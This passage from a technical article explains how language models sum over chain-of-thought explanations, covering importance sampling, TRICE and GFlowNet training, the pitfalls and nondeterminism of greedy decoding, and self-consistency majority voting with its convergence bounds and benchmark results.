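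Boyd and colleagues estimated the probability that a sentence written by the language model GPT-2 would end after a given number of tokens, up to 30. A good proposal was easy to build for this problem. It excluded disallowed tokens at each step and rescaled the probabilities of the rest, which cut the variance to about a sixth of that of ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation. This method doesn't carry over to explanations, because no list of disallowed tokens separates those that end in the answer 20 from those that end in the answer 21.

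Geh and colleagues used a similar proposal for sampling ways to split a text into tokens, because ordinary samples hardly ever reproduced the required text. Every estimate that was far from the standard split's probability came from a run that never drew that split. An importance-sampling estimate can be badly wrong in this way even when the sampled weights show no sign of a problem.

### Training a model to approximate the posterior

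Training raises the same problem. To raise the log marginal of a known correct answer, training has to average over the posterior, making each explanation that leads to the answer more probable in proportion to its posterior probability. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* does this with TRICE, a method that uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that reach a target distribution through a series of random updates.

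TRICE stores one explanation for each training question. In each round the model writes a new explanation, which replaces the stored one only if it reaches the correct answer. Training then makes the correct stored explanations more likely, and a refinement also uses the incorrect attempts. On average, a question gets a new stored explanation every 1 / m(a | x) attempts, so the explanations for hard questions change slowly.

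The study tuned a set of vectors placed before the prompt of Google's PaLM 2-M and left the model's weights unchanged. On 27 hard BIG-bench tasks, TRICE averaged 72.8% with greedy decoding, compared with 64.6% for rejection sampling, which draws several explanations and trains only on the correct ones. TRICE is the more elaborate approximation of the posterior, but it did worse on GSM8K, scoring 74.7% against 77.9% for rejection sampling.

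The TRICE team had also tried importance weights, with a second model that saw the correct answer and proposed explanations for it. In some runs the explanations shrank to nothing. A long explanation's weight is a product of many ratios, most slightly below 1, so short explanations tended to get the highest weights. Careful tuning prevented this, but then the second model imitated ordinary explanations, mistakes included, and just added the correct answer at the end. In one run, its divergence from the original model was 0.61 nats up to the final answer and 42.5 nats from there on.

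Hu and colleagues used a generative flow network (GFlowNet) to train the language model GPT-J to sample from the posterior directly. This method trains the model to write each explanation with probability proportional to its reward. With p(e, a | x) as the reward, a perfectly trained sampler would match the posterior. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead pushes the model towards the few explanations with the highest reward.

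They tested this on addition and subtraction with a calculator that could handle two numbers at a time. The training data contained 50 worked examples and 1,000 questions with answers, all involving three or four numbers. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
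| Training on worked examples | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet training | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

The advantage was smaller for telling opinions from facts in film reviews, a task that needs less planning. With 10 labelled examples, GFlowNet training reached 71.4% accuracy and ordinary training 64.3%. With 50, ordinary training was slightly ahead, at 89.7% to 87.7%.

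Zhou and colleagues continued this work with models that write much longer explanations. They replaced the log marginal with a lower bound that can be estimated by drawing K explanations from a proposal, averaging their weights, and taking the logarithm. The expected value of this logarithm never exceeds ln m(a | x) and rises towards it as K grows. For answer B with equal proposal probabilities, the bound corresponds to a marginal of about 0.33 when K is 1 and 0.37 when K is 2, compared with the true 0.40.

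The proposal came from a second model that received a correct answer as a hint. Over thousands of tokens the weights varied too much to use, so Zhou and colleagues replaced the product of token ratios with its geometric mean, the typical ratio for one token. They acknowledge that this introduces bias. The change keeps training stable, but the weights no longer accurately estimate the marginal.

Accuracy still improved. The 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.4% after ordinary training on the same problems. Without the answer hint, the average fell to 48.2%. *ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar bound to reasoning in the form of vectors instead of text.

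Zhou and colleagues also showed that, in the reinforcement learning behind many reasoning models, the expected reward equals the total marginal probability of the correct answers if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Such training can therefore raise the sum by sampling, without computing it. However, raising the marginal instead of its logarithm multiplies each question's influence by the marginal. A question the model gets right 1% of the time then has a fiftieth of the relative weight of one it gets right half the time, which biases training towards easier questions.

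### A new question, and a single term

All these methods train on questions with known answers. A trained model can then answer new questions by ordinary sampling, but training changes the marginals, so the samples estimate the trained model's marginals rather than the original model's.

Someone who only prompts a model could try importance sampling on a new question by giving the model each possible answer as a hint, asking for an explanation that leads to it, and weighting the results. This requires a list of candidate answers and the model's token probabilities with and without the hint. The hinted explanations must also closely resemble those the model would write without the hint, and the TRICE experiments suggest this is hard to achieve. Dohan and colleagues suggested using language models as proposal distributions in 2022 but tested nothing beyond rejection sampling.

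The cheapest substitute is the single term that Ye and Durrett used to rank explanations for a prompt, which requires known answers but no training. To score a set of explanations, they took the solved examples in pairs, put example i in the prompt with its explanation, and simplified the score for example j's answer as follows:

log Σₑ p(e, aⱼ | example i, question j) is replaced by log p(eⱼ, aⱼ | example i, question j)

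Here eⱼ is the explanation of example j that the set already contains. With eight examples and eight candidate explanations for each, 3,584 of these probabilities are enough to score all 16.8 million possible sets.

Replacing the sum with its largest term underestimates it whenever other explanations could lead to the same answer. This can change the ranking if candidates lose different fractions of their sums. In the small model, the largest terms are 0.24 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.36 for C. A and C lose nothing, while B loses more than half of its 0.40 and drops from first place to last.

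With long explanations, the score may also depend more on how predictable the wording is than on how well the explanation supports the answer. The logarithm of the single term is log p(e | x) + log p(a | x, e), and the first part grows in magnitude with every token. At 60 nats it can easily outweigh the second. The TRICE paper suggests that training on human-written explanations did less well on GSM8K for a similar reason, which is that specifying how someone phrases an argument takes far more information than specifying the argument itself.

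Ye and Durrett's results only partly fit this. The one-term score failed on e-SNLI, as described earlier, but it helped slightly on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer (77.1% against 76.2% for random choice), and on GSM8K (65.7% against 65.1%). They also tried a score that ignored the explanation's probability and checked only whether the predicted answers agreed with a majority vote. It did better than the one-term score on e-SNLI (80.4%) and GSM8K (66.4%), but on StrategyQA it reached 74.3%, worse than random choice.

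## Greedy decoding puts one explanation in place of all

Ye and Durrett's one-term score requires a known answer and an already written explanation, and a new question comes with neither. Greedy decoding produces both in a single pass, and it was long the standard way to run prompts with explanations. It keeps only one term of the sum, and that term is not always the largest.

### Two substitutions

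An exact calculation would return the marginal mode, the answer with the largest total probability over all explanations. Keeping only the largest term in each total gives the joint mode, the most probable complete output. Finding the joint mode would require a search through all outputs, so greedy decoding instead chooses the most probable token at each step, which produces the greedy path. In the small model, the marginal mode, the joint mode and the greedy path each give a different answer.

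| Target | What has the highest probability | Output | Probability | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal mode | The answer, over all explanations | U, U2; U, U3; V, V2 | 0.40 | B |
| Joint mode | The complete output | V, V1 | 0.36 | C |
| Greedy path | Each step, given the steps before it | U, U1 | 0.24 | A |

Greedy decoding loses C at the first step and B at the second. It first picks U over V, 0.6 to 0.4, ignoring that V leads to a step with probability 0.9. After U, the answer B has probability 0.6, but U2 and U3 split this equally, so greedy decoding picks U1, which has probability 0.4. Aboulalaâ states the general rule behind the first loss, that maximising each factor of a product in turn does not necessarily maximise the product.

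If each answer's marginal probability were its chance of being correct, the joint mode would be right 36% of the time and greedy decoding only 24%, which is worse than the 35% for a single random sample. The gap would be much wider if U led to 100 equally likely second steps, because the greedy path would then have a probability of 0.006, while V1 would still have 0.36.

Dohan and colleagues described a substitute, which is to answer from the single most probable thought. The result depends on where the thought ends, but the marginals do not. If the thought includes both steps, the most probable one is V, V1, and the answer is C. If it includes only the first step, the most probable one is U, and the answer is B.

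### When one explanation is enough

Greedy decoding always returns the marginal mode if the greedy path has a probability above one half, because all other outputs together then have less than one half and no other answer can be more probable. Short, predictable outputs can meet this condition. In a 600-token output, however, the chosen tokens would need a typical probability of about 99.9% each, and in a 3,000-token output about 99.98%. A less probable path can also be enough if the remaining probability is spread over many answers. For example, a path with a probability of 0.3 leads to the marginal mode when no other answer has a total probability above 0.3.

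Agreement among explanations is a more useful condition because it does not depend on length. If every explanation a model might write for the bus question ends in 20, the greedy one does too, however improbable its exact wording. If explanations ending in 20 have 95% of the probability, the greedy one probably ends in 20 as well, but it could belong to the other 5%.

The greedy path can differ systematically from the explanations a model usually writes when sampled. Aboulalaâ compares the most probable text to the most probable run of tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Over 100 tosses, that run is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, and a typical run has about ten tails. An explanation made entirely of top-ranked tokens may similarly lack the occasional less likely step, such as rechecking a calculation, that many sampled explanations contain.

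### Why it became the default

Researchers associated sampling with open-ended writing. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* notes that researchers generally used greedy decoding for reasoning tasks because these have fixed answers. Greedy decoding is also convenient because it needs only one output and no vote, and in principle it gives the same result every time.

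Greedy decoding and drawing a single random sample both take one pass and need no vote, so the amount of computation is not a reason to prefer greedy decoding. The same paper reports that greedy decoding was slightly more accurate with UL2, a Google model with 20 billion weights. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, greedy decoding scored 10.7% and a single sample averaged 9.5%. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options each, greedy decoding scored 23.6% and a single sample averaged 19.7%. Guessing would score 20% on AQuA, so this is weak evidence about how well either method suits a model that can do the task.

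Greedy decoding needs no vote, which helps when a program cannot easily check whether two answers match, as with proofs or essays. A program still has to find the answer in the text, and how it does so can greatly affect the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one fixed set of Qwen3-8B's greedy outputs on GSM8K with three rules for finding the final number. The scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

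Many people use greedy decoding mainly because they expect it to be repeatable. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists several uses that rely on this, including benchmark tests, models that grade other models' work, software regression tests, and training one model on another's outputs. However, the same prompt can still produce different text under greedy decoding.

### Different outputs at temperature zero

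Programs decode greedily when the temperature is set to 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of the 1,000 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

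The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the computer rounds the first sum, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab found that differences between runs are not caused by the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finishing in an unpredictable order and so adding numbers in a different order each time, although this is a common explanation. When it repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also describes rounding and parallel processing as only part of the explanation.

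The rest lies in how servers group requests. To save time, a server processes several users' requests in one batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so the same request can get slightly different token scores at different times. This usually leaves the top token unchanged, but if the top two are almost tied, it can swap them, and the model then computes every later token from a different text.

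Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded one such swap. In one run, the token "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, but in another run with the same model and question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They then measured how much greedy accuracy varied across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. BF16 is a common 16-bit number format, and FP32 is a more precise 32-bit one. The figures are standard deviations in percentage points.

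| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 |

AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points and a few changed answers have a large effect on the score. MATH500 has 500 questions, so changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. The reasoning models varied more than the others in BF16, partly because they write much longer explanations, which are more likely to contain a near-tie. The length of these explanations also varied. For the first model in the table, the token count for the same AIME question had an average standard deviation of about 9,200. Both the answer from a single greedy output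 and the compute it takes can therefore be unpredictable.

In another test, Verma changed only the software component that computes attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and the generated text changed for 39% to 55% of prompts. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature 0 varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs. Different text does not always mean a different answer. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct.

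A small change in the probabilities can switch greedy decoding to a different explanation while barely changing the answer marginals. Suppose the small model gave U a probability of 0.5001 and V 0.4999. Greedy decoding would return A, but if a rounding difference swapped the two probabilities, greedy decoding would return C. The swap would change each answer's marginal by less than 0.0002.

Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows generation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 outputs about Feynman then matched. In a separate speed test with Qwen3-8B, the change increased the time to generate 1,000 short outputs from 26 to 42 seconds, or by about 62%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a later version that increases the time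 by about 34%.

LMSYS's version also works with sampling, so users who fix the random number generator's seed can repeat a sampled output exactly. This removes most of greedy decoding's advantage in repeatability. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several outputs per question and reporting the average accuracy with error bars when there is enough computing power. For a single greedy run, they recommend FP32.

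### Whether a better search would help

Greedy decoding often misses the joint mode. Beam search considers more candidates by keeping several partial outputs, called beams, at each step. With one beam, it is the same as greedy decoding. With two, it keeps both U and V in the small model and finds the joint mode, V1, which gives the answer C. It will not return B with any number of beams, because it never adds up the probabilities of the outputs that end in B.

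A better search can even miss the marginal mode when greedy decoding finds it. Suppose that U1 also led to B. The marginal probability of B would then be 0.64, and greedy decoding would return B. Beam search with two beams would still find V1 and return C, whose marginal probability is 0.36.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* tested beam search with UL2. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

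| Task | 1 beam (greedy) | 5 beams | 10 beams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA | 23.6 | 19.3 | 16.1 |
| MultiArith | 10.7 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

More beams lowered accuracy on AQuA and made little difference on MultiArith, but UL2 was so weak on both tasks that these results are little evidence about stronger models. The paper also tested sample-and-rank with a version of GPT-3. This method samples several outputs and returns the answer from the most probable one. Its accuracy rose with the number of samples, so looking for a more probable output can help, but it rose much less than the accuracy of a vote over the same number of samples.

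Searching for a more probable explanation does not help if the model assigns a higher probability to a wrong explanation than to a right one. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He looked for this in proofs about invented creatures, written by the OpenAI model text-davinci-002. In one problem, the model had to determine whether Polly, an "impus", was angry. Four deductions established that Polly was a "yumpus", and the rule "Each yumpus is angry" then gave the answer. In one wrong proof, the model reached "yumpus" but skipped that rule, continued through further categories, and concluded that Polly was not angry.

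Saparov and He compared the average log probability per token of the sampled proofs. It was −0.022 for this wrong proof and −0.047 for a correct one, or typical token probabilities of 97.8% and 95.4%. The wrong proof is also more probable as a whole if the two proofs have similar numbers of tokens per sentence. This needs checking separately because a per-token average can favour a longer text, and the wrong proof has 17 sentences while the correct one has 11.

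They saw the same pattern in other problems that the model got wrong, and concluded that beam search and similar methods would not help it plan a proof. They inferred this from the examples they inspected and did not run beam search. Their self-consistency test, described earlier, supports the inference, because combining 40 samples per problem did not produce significantly more valid proofs than greedy decoding. A wider search or more samples can't help much when the model assigns a higher probability to the wrong proof.

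The errors they found also show how one early choice can decide the rest of an explanation. In the hardest problems about invented creatures, 93.2% of the individual steps were logically valid. Incorrect proofs most often first went wrong at a valid deduction that did not lead towards the goal. The longer the model continued from there, the less likely it was to return to the correct proof.

### Loops and the advice for reasoning models

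Several developers now advise against greedy decoding for their reasoning models. In its documentation for Qwen3's thinking mode, Alibaba tells users "DO NOT use greedy decoding" because it can worsen performance and cause endless repetition. It recommends a temperature of 0.6, with top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 20. According to Aboulalaâ, DeepSeek recommends temperatures between 0.5 and 0.7 because lower ones can cause endless repetition and higher ones can cause incoherence.

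Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0, warning that lower values may cause looping or degraded performance. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives the same advice and says these problems occur particularly in complex mathematical and reasoning tasks.

People who use some newer models through the developers' services cannot request greedy decoding by setting the temperature to 0. According to Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, Google's documentation says that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore temperature, top-p and top-k settings, and that future generations will reject requests containing them. Claude 5 Sonnet and most of OpenAI's reasoning models have similar restrictions, as noted earlier.

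Recommended sampling settings for open models can differ between versions and even within one page. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, PhilippeEiffel pointed out that the page for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gives two sets of settings for reasoning tasks with thinking switched off. They differ in top-p and top-k, but both use a temperature of 1.0.

Experiments support the warnings about repetition. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested open models at temperature 0 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and allowed reasoning models up to about 30,000 tokens per answer. It counted an output as looping if the same sequence of 30 items appeared at least 20 times. Every reasoning model looped on some questions. Larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family, and some reasoning models looped heavily while the corresponding instruction-tuned models hardly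 looped.

Aboulalaâ attributes such loops to feedback. Once a model has written a phrase, it predicts the next token from text that includes that phrase, which can make another repetition more likely. Greedy decoding stays in the loop as long as the repeating token remains the most probable, but sampling can leave it. If the token that continues the loop has a probability of 95% at every step, a sampler has only about a 21% chance of repeating a 30-token phrase in full.

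Greedy decoding can also fail when most explanations agree, because it can get stuck in a loop. Suppose 90% of a model's sampled explanations reach the answer 20, but the greedy path repeats itself until it reaches the token limit. The marginal mode is 20, but greedy decoding returns no answer.

Greedy decoding does not always do worse than sampling. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the two on two model-task pairs, using 60 questions for each pair and drawing three samples per question at temperature 0.6. The last column gives the share of questions on which the samples' answers agreed.

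| Model and task | Greedy accuracy | Average sampled accuracy | Agreement among samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics (MATH) | 66.7% | 60.0% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, logical reasoning (ProsQA) | 95.0% | 97.2% | 93% |

The two methods' results were closer on the task where the samples agreed more often, as the agreement condition would suggest, but two cases are not enough to establish a pattern. The larger difference was on MATH, where a model not trained specifically for long reasoning answered four more questions out of 60 correctly with greedy decoding. The reasoning model did slightly better with sampling. Both differences are smaller than the 9.15-point standard deviation that Yuan and colleagues found for greedy decoding of a DeepSeek-R1 model on AIME when they changed only the hardware and batch size.

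## Self-consistency samples explanations and counts answers

Self-consistency samples several outputs and returns the most common answer. This takes more computation than following one greedy explanation, but it estimates the full sum over explanations without extra training, a second model or access to the token probabilities.

### The procedure

1. Put the question in a prompt that makes the model explain before it answers.
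2. Sample n outputs independently, with the same prompt and settings.
3. Extract the answer from each output and ignore the explanation.
4. Count how often each answer occurs and return the most frequent one.

Suppose ten runs of the small model give the answers A, B, C, B, C, B, B, A, C, B. B has five votes, C has three and A has two, so the program returns B. Most papers call this a majority vote, although the winner needs only more votes than any other answer, and B wins here with exactly half.

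The third step depends on the task. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* took the first number after the words "The answer is" for arithmetic problems, and all the text after those words for commonsense questions. Hariri and colleagues exclude outputs without a readable answer from the vote. They also decide in advance how to break ties and what to do if no output has an answer. Several different explanations may have led to the winning answer, so choosing which one to show the user is a separate decision.

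Ties matter most when there are few samples. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) break them at random in *Which Answers Agree?*, a study of how to measure the accuracy of voting. Under that rule, two samples are no better than one, because the program picks one of them at random whenever they disagree. The small model still returns B 40% of the time, and a third sample raises that only to 42%.

### Why counting answers adds up explanations

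The vote share of an answer a is the fraction of the n sampled outputs that end in a:

vote share of a = (1/n) × Σᵢ (1 if aᵢ = a, otherwise 0)

Each output ends in answer a with probability m(a | x), so each term and their average have expected value m(a | x). The vote share is therefore an unbiased estimate of the answer marginal. Estimating a quantity from random samples is called the Monte Carlo method. If the samples are independent, the variance of the estimate is m(1 − m)/n. For B with 40 samples, the standard deviation is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 40) ≈ 0.077, so its vote share usually falls between about 32% and 48%.

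Counting answers implicitly sums over explanations. The fraction of samples with both explanation e and answer a estimates the joint probability p(e, a | x). Adding these fractions over all explanations gives the fraction of samples that end in a. In the ten runs above, if two of B's five votes came through U2 and three through U3, the sum is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, the same fraction obtained by counting B's votes directly.

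The variance formula does not depend on the number of possible explanations. In the earlier example of a 600-token explanation with 10²⁶ typical versions, 40 samples would almost certainly all be different, and they would provide almost no information about the probability of any one explanation. They would still estimate the marginal of a common answer to within about eight percentage points. But they would usually miss a rare answer, since one with a marginal of 0.001 would be missing from 96% of 40-sample votes.

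The estimate applies to the distribution the program samples from, and a temperature other than 1 changes that distribution. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) reports that the diversity of the samples affects both the accuracy at which voting levels off and how quickly it levels off.

The earlier scoring argument for choosing the mode of the marginal distribution also justifies returning the most frequent answer. Hariri and colleagues show that self-consistency is the same minimum Bayes risk rule, with vote shares replacing the marginal probabilities.

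The vote share is unbiased only for an answer chosen before looking at the votes. The winner's share tends to be too high, because an answer is more likely to win when it gets extra votes by chance. With one sample, the winner always has 100%.

### How quickly the vote settles

Since vote shares vary by chance, the most frequent answer in a set of samples may not be the marginal mode. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that the probability of such a miss falls exponentially with the number of samples. Let δ be the gap between the two largest answer marginals and |A| the number of possible answers. Then

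P(the vote misses the marginal mode) ≤ |A| × e^(−nδ²/2)

The proof compares the mode with one rival at a time. Each sample changes the mode's lead by +1 if it ends in the mode, −1 if it ends in the rival and 0 otherwise. On average, the lead grows by at least δ per sample. The vote can go wrong only if a rival has at least as many votes as the mode after n samples, which puts the lead at least nδ below its expected value. For each rival, the probability of this is at most e^(−nδ²/2) by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of bounded random terms falls far from its mean. Summing this bound over all rivals gives the formula. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) states the same bound with |A| − 1 in place of |A|, because the mode has only |A| − 1 rivals.

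As n grows, accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of questions whose marginal mode is correct. The theorem assumes each question has a single mode. If two answers tie for first place, the vote does not converge to either one.

In the small model, δ is 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04, and the bound is useless at ordinary sample sizes, since it exceeds 1 with 40 samples. A normal approximation is more informative. Each sample changes B's lead over C by a mean of 0.04, with a variance of 0.40 + 0.36 − 0.04² ≈ 0.758. The table compares the resulting probability that C is ahead, counting a tie as half, with the Hoeffding bound for this pair of answers.

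| Samples | C ahead of B (normal approximation) | Hoeffding bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 44% | 99% |
| 40 | 39% | 97% |
| 160 | 28% | 88% |
| 640 | 12% | 60% |
| 1,280 | 5% | 36% |
| 2,560 | 1% | 13% |

A sometimes wins the vote, so B comes first only about 60% of the time with 40 samples. That is better than the 40% for a single sample, but far from reliable. Exponential convergence can be very slow when the rate, δ²/2, is 0.0008.

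The number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/δ², where δ is the gap between the marginals of the two leading answers. If those marginals were 0.60 and 0.20, 11 samples would be enough to reduce the runner-up's chance of winning the vote to 5%. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that about 2 ln(1/ε)/δ² samples are enough to keep self-consistency's probability of failure below ε. It also shows that, in the worst case, a vote with 1/δ² samples or fewer fails with a probability that does not shrink as the gap narrows. For a gap of 0.04, 1/δ² is 625.

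A better way of counting would not remove the need for this many samples. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) proves that any procedure that certifies a given answer as the marginal mode, while limiting the risk of a false certificate, needs on the order of 1/δ² samples in the worst case, unless the answer itself is very rare. Certification is difficult partly because the full list of possible answers is often unknown, so an answer that has not yet appeared could be more probable than the most frequent answer so far. Even a valid certificate shows only that the answer is the model's most probable one, and it may still be wrong.

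The gap also explains why a model's accuracy on single samples does not determine its accuracy under majority voting. Gui and colleagues describe 20 stored outputs, eight of them correct, from which a program draws nine at random and takes a vote. If the 12 wrong outputs all give the same answer, the vote is correct 20.5% of the time. If they give 12 different answers, it is correct 97.8% of the time. A record that marks each output only as right or wrong would be the same in both cases.

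### Estimation error and model error

More samples bring the vote shares closer to the answer marginals, but the marginals themselves may be poor guides to the truth. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025) separate these two problems in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*. They treat an answer's vote share as a degree of confidence and compare it with the truth, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The expected squared difference is

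m(1 − m)/n + (m − truth)²

The first term is the estimation error, which halves when the number of samples doubles. The second is the model error, which does not depend on the number of samples.

If B is correct, its model error is (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. Its estimation error is 0.24 with one sample and 0.006 with 40. By this measure, 40 samples are almost as good as infinitely many, yet a vote over 40 samples still fails to choose B about 40% of the time. The squared error is calculated for each answer's share separately, whereas the vote depends on which of two nearly equal shares is larger, so even a small estimation error can change the result.

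A large model error is sometimes harmless. If B is correct, its 0.36 doesn't affect the result in the long run, because B has the largest marginal and eventually always wins the vote. If C is correct, however, more samples eventually make the result worse, because the vote settles on B.

Averaged over a benchmark, the eventual gain from voting instead of drawing a single sample is

(share of questions whose marginal mode is correct) − (average marginal of the correct answer)

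The gain from self-consistency is largest when the correct answer is usually the most common one but makes up only a modest share of the samples. The gain is small when nearly every sample is already correct, and it can be negative when a wrong answer is often the most common.

### Using probabilities to reduce the noise

A program with access to token probabilities does not have to give each sampled answer a full vote. After each explanation, it can record the probability of every candidate answer and average these probabilities:

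estimate for a = (1/n) × Σᵢ p(a | x, eᵢ)

This is also an unbiased estimate, because the answer marginal is by definition the average of p(a | x, e) over the explanations a model writes. Its variance is never larger than that of the vote share. To see why, write p for p(a | x, e). The law of total variance splits the variance of a single vote into two parts:

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

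Averaging removes the first part, which is the noise from drawing an answer at random once the explanation is complete, but not the second, which comes from differences between explanations.

In the small model, suppose only the first step counts as the explanation. The probability of B is then 0.6 after U and 0.1 after V. A single vote for B has a variance of 0.24, of which 0.18 is noise from drawing the answer and 0.06 comes from the difference between U and V. Averaging the probabilities instead of counting votes leaves only the 0.06, so ten explanations estimate B's marginal as precisely as 40 votes. Averaging helps less in telling B from C, because U and V favour different answers. Reducing C's chance of being ahead to 5% takes about 800 samples instead of 1,280.

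If both steps count as the explanation, each explanation determines the answer. Then p(a | x, e) is always 0 or 1, so averaging it gives the vote share, which is no improvement over counting answers.

Real explanations are usually close to this second case, as in the bus example. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how strongly the explanation determines the answer by comparing the log probabilities of the chosen option letter and the next best letter. The experiment drew 64 samples per question from Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Even among samples that disagreed with the most frequent answer, the median difference was at least 20.4 nats, which makes the chosen letter about 700 million times as probable as the next. At least three quarters of these samples had a difference above 10 nats, a ratio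 of about 22,000. At that ratio the chosen letter has a probability of about 0.9999, so using this probability instead of a full vote changes almost nothing.

A program could cut the explanation off earlier, before it determines the answer. There would then be more noise to remove, but computing p(a | x, e) would require summing over every possible continuation of the explanation, which is infeasible for a long text.

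The same variance argument is more useful for measuring how well voting works. A researcher with 64 stored outputs per question could estimate the accuracy of a nine-sample vote by drawing nine of them once, but averaging over many sets of nine is less noisy. Gui and colleagues derived a method that computes the average over all such sets exactly from the answer counts, and it was usually faster than drawing 2,000 sets at random.

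Zhou, Tan and colleagues add up the model's joint probabilities for the distinct sampled outputs that share an answer. In the small model, 40 samples include all five possible outputs about 80% of the time, which makes the totals exact. In their formula, the estimation error shrinks like (1 − m/k)ⁿ, where k is the number of explanations that lead to the answer. If k is enormous, 1 − m/k is almost 1, and the sampled outputs cover almost none of the sum.

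In their experiments with InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B, an open mathematics model, this method needed 32 samples on the MATH benchmark to match the best accuracy that voting reached with 64. On MathOdyssey and OlympiadBench, it needed as many samples as voting did. It needed fewer samples than voting on all the mathematics benchmarks only after they added a rule that discards improbable outputs, which changes the quantity it estimates.

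### The results from 2022

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* compared voting with greedy decoding on UL2, LaMDA, PaLM and two versions of GPT-3. Both methods used the same prompts, and the models had no further training for these tasks. Each vote used 40 sampled outputs, and the reported accuracies are averages over ten runs. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers with greedy decoding, then with voting.

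| Model | GSM8K | AQuA | StrategyQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UL2 (20 billion weights) | 4.1 → 7.3 | 23.6 → 26.9 | 53.3 → 54.9 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1 → 27.7 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 65.4 → 67.8 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 → 78.0 | 39.8 → 52.0 | 73.4 → 79.8 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5 → 74.4 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 75.3 → 81.6 |

Self-consistency raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 points, a gain large enough to make voting a standard method. On these grade-school maths problems, PaLM evidently often gave the correct answer more total probability than any other answer, even when its greedy explanation was wrong. One such problem described a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The greedy output computed the distance between the stops as 60 − 20 = 40 miles. One sampled explanation reached the correct 25 miles by subtracting both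 distances from 60, and another did so by placing the second stop at mile 45.

Voting could not help when the model hardly ever produced the correct answer. On the task of joining the last letters of four words, UL2 scored 0.0% with both greedy decoding and self-consistency.

The method also reversed a loss caused by explanations. On e-SNLI, PaLM scored 85.8% without explanations, 81.0% with greedy explanations and 88.4% with voting. The drop with greedy explanations fits Ye and Durrett's finding, described earlier, that explaining first can reduce accuracy on this task. At least for PaLM, the loss came from relying on a single explanation.

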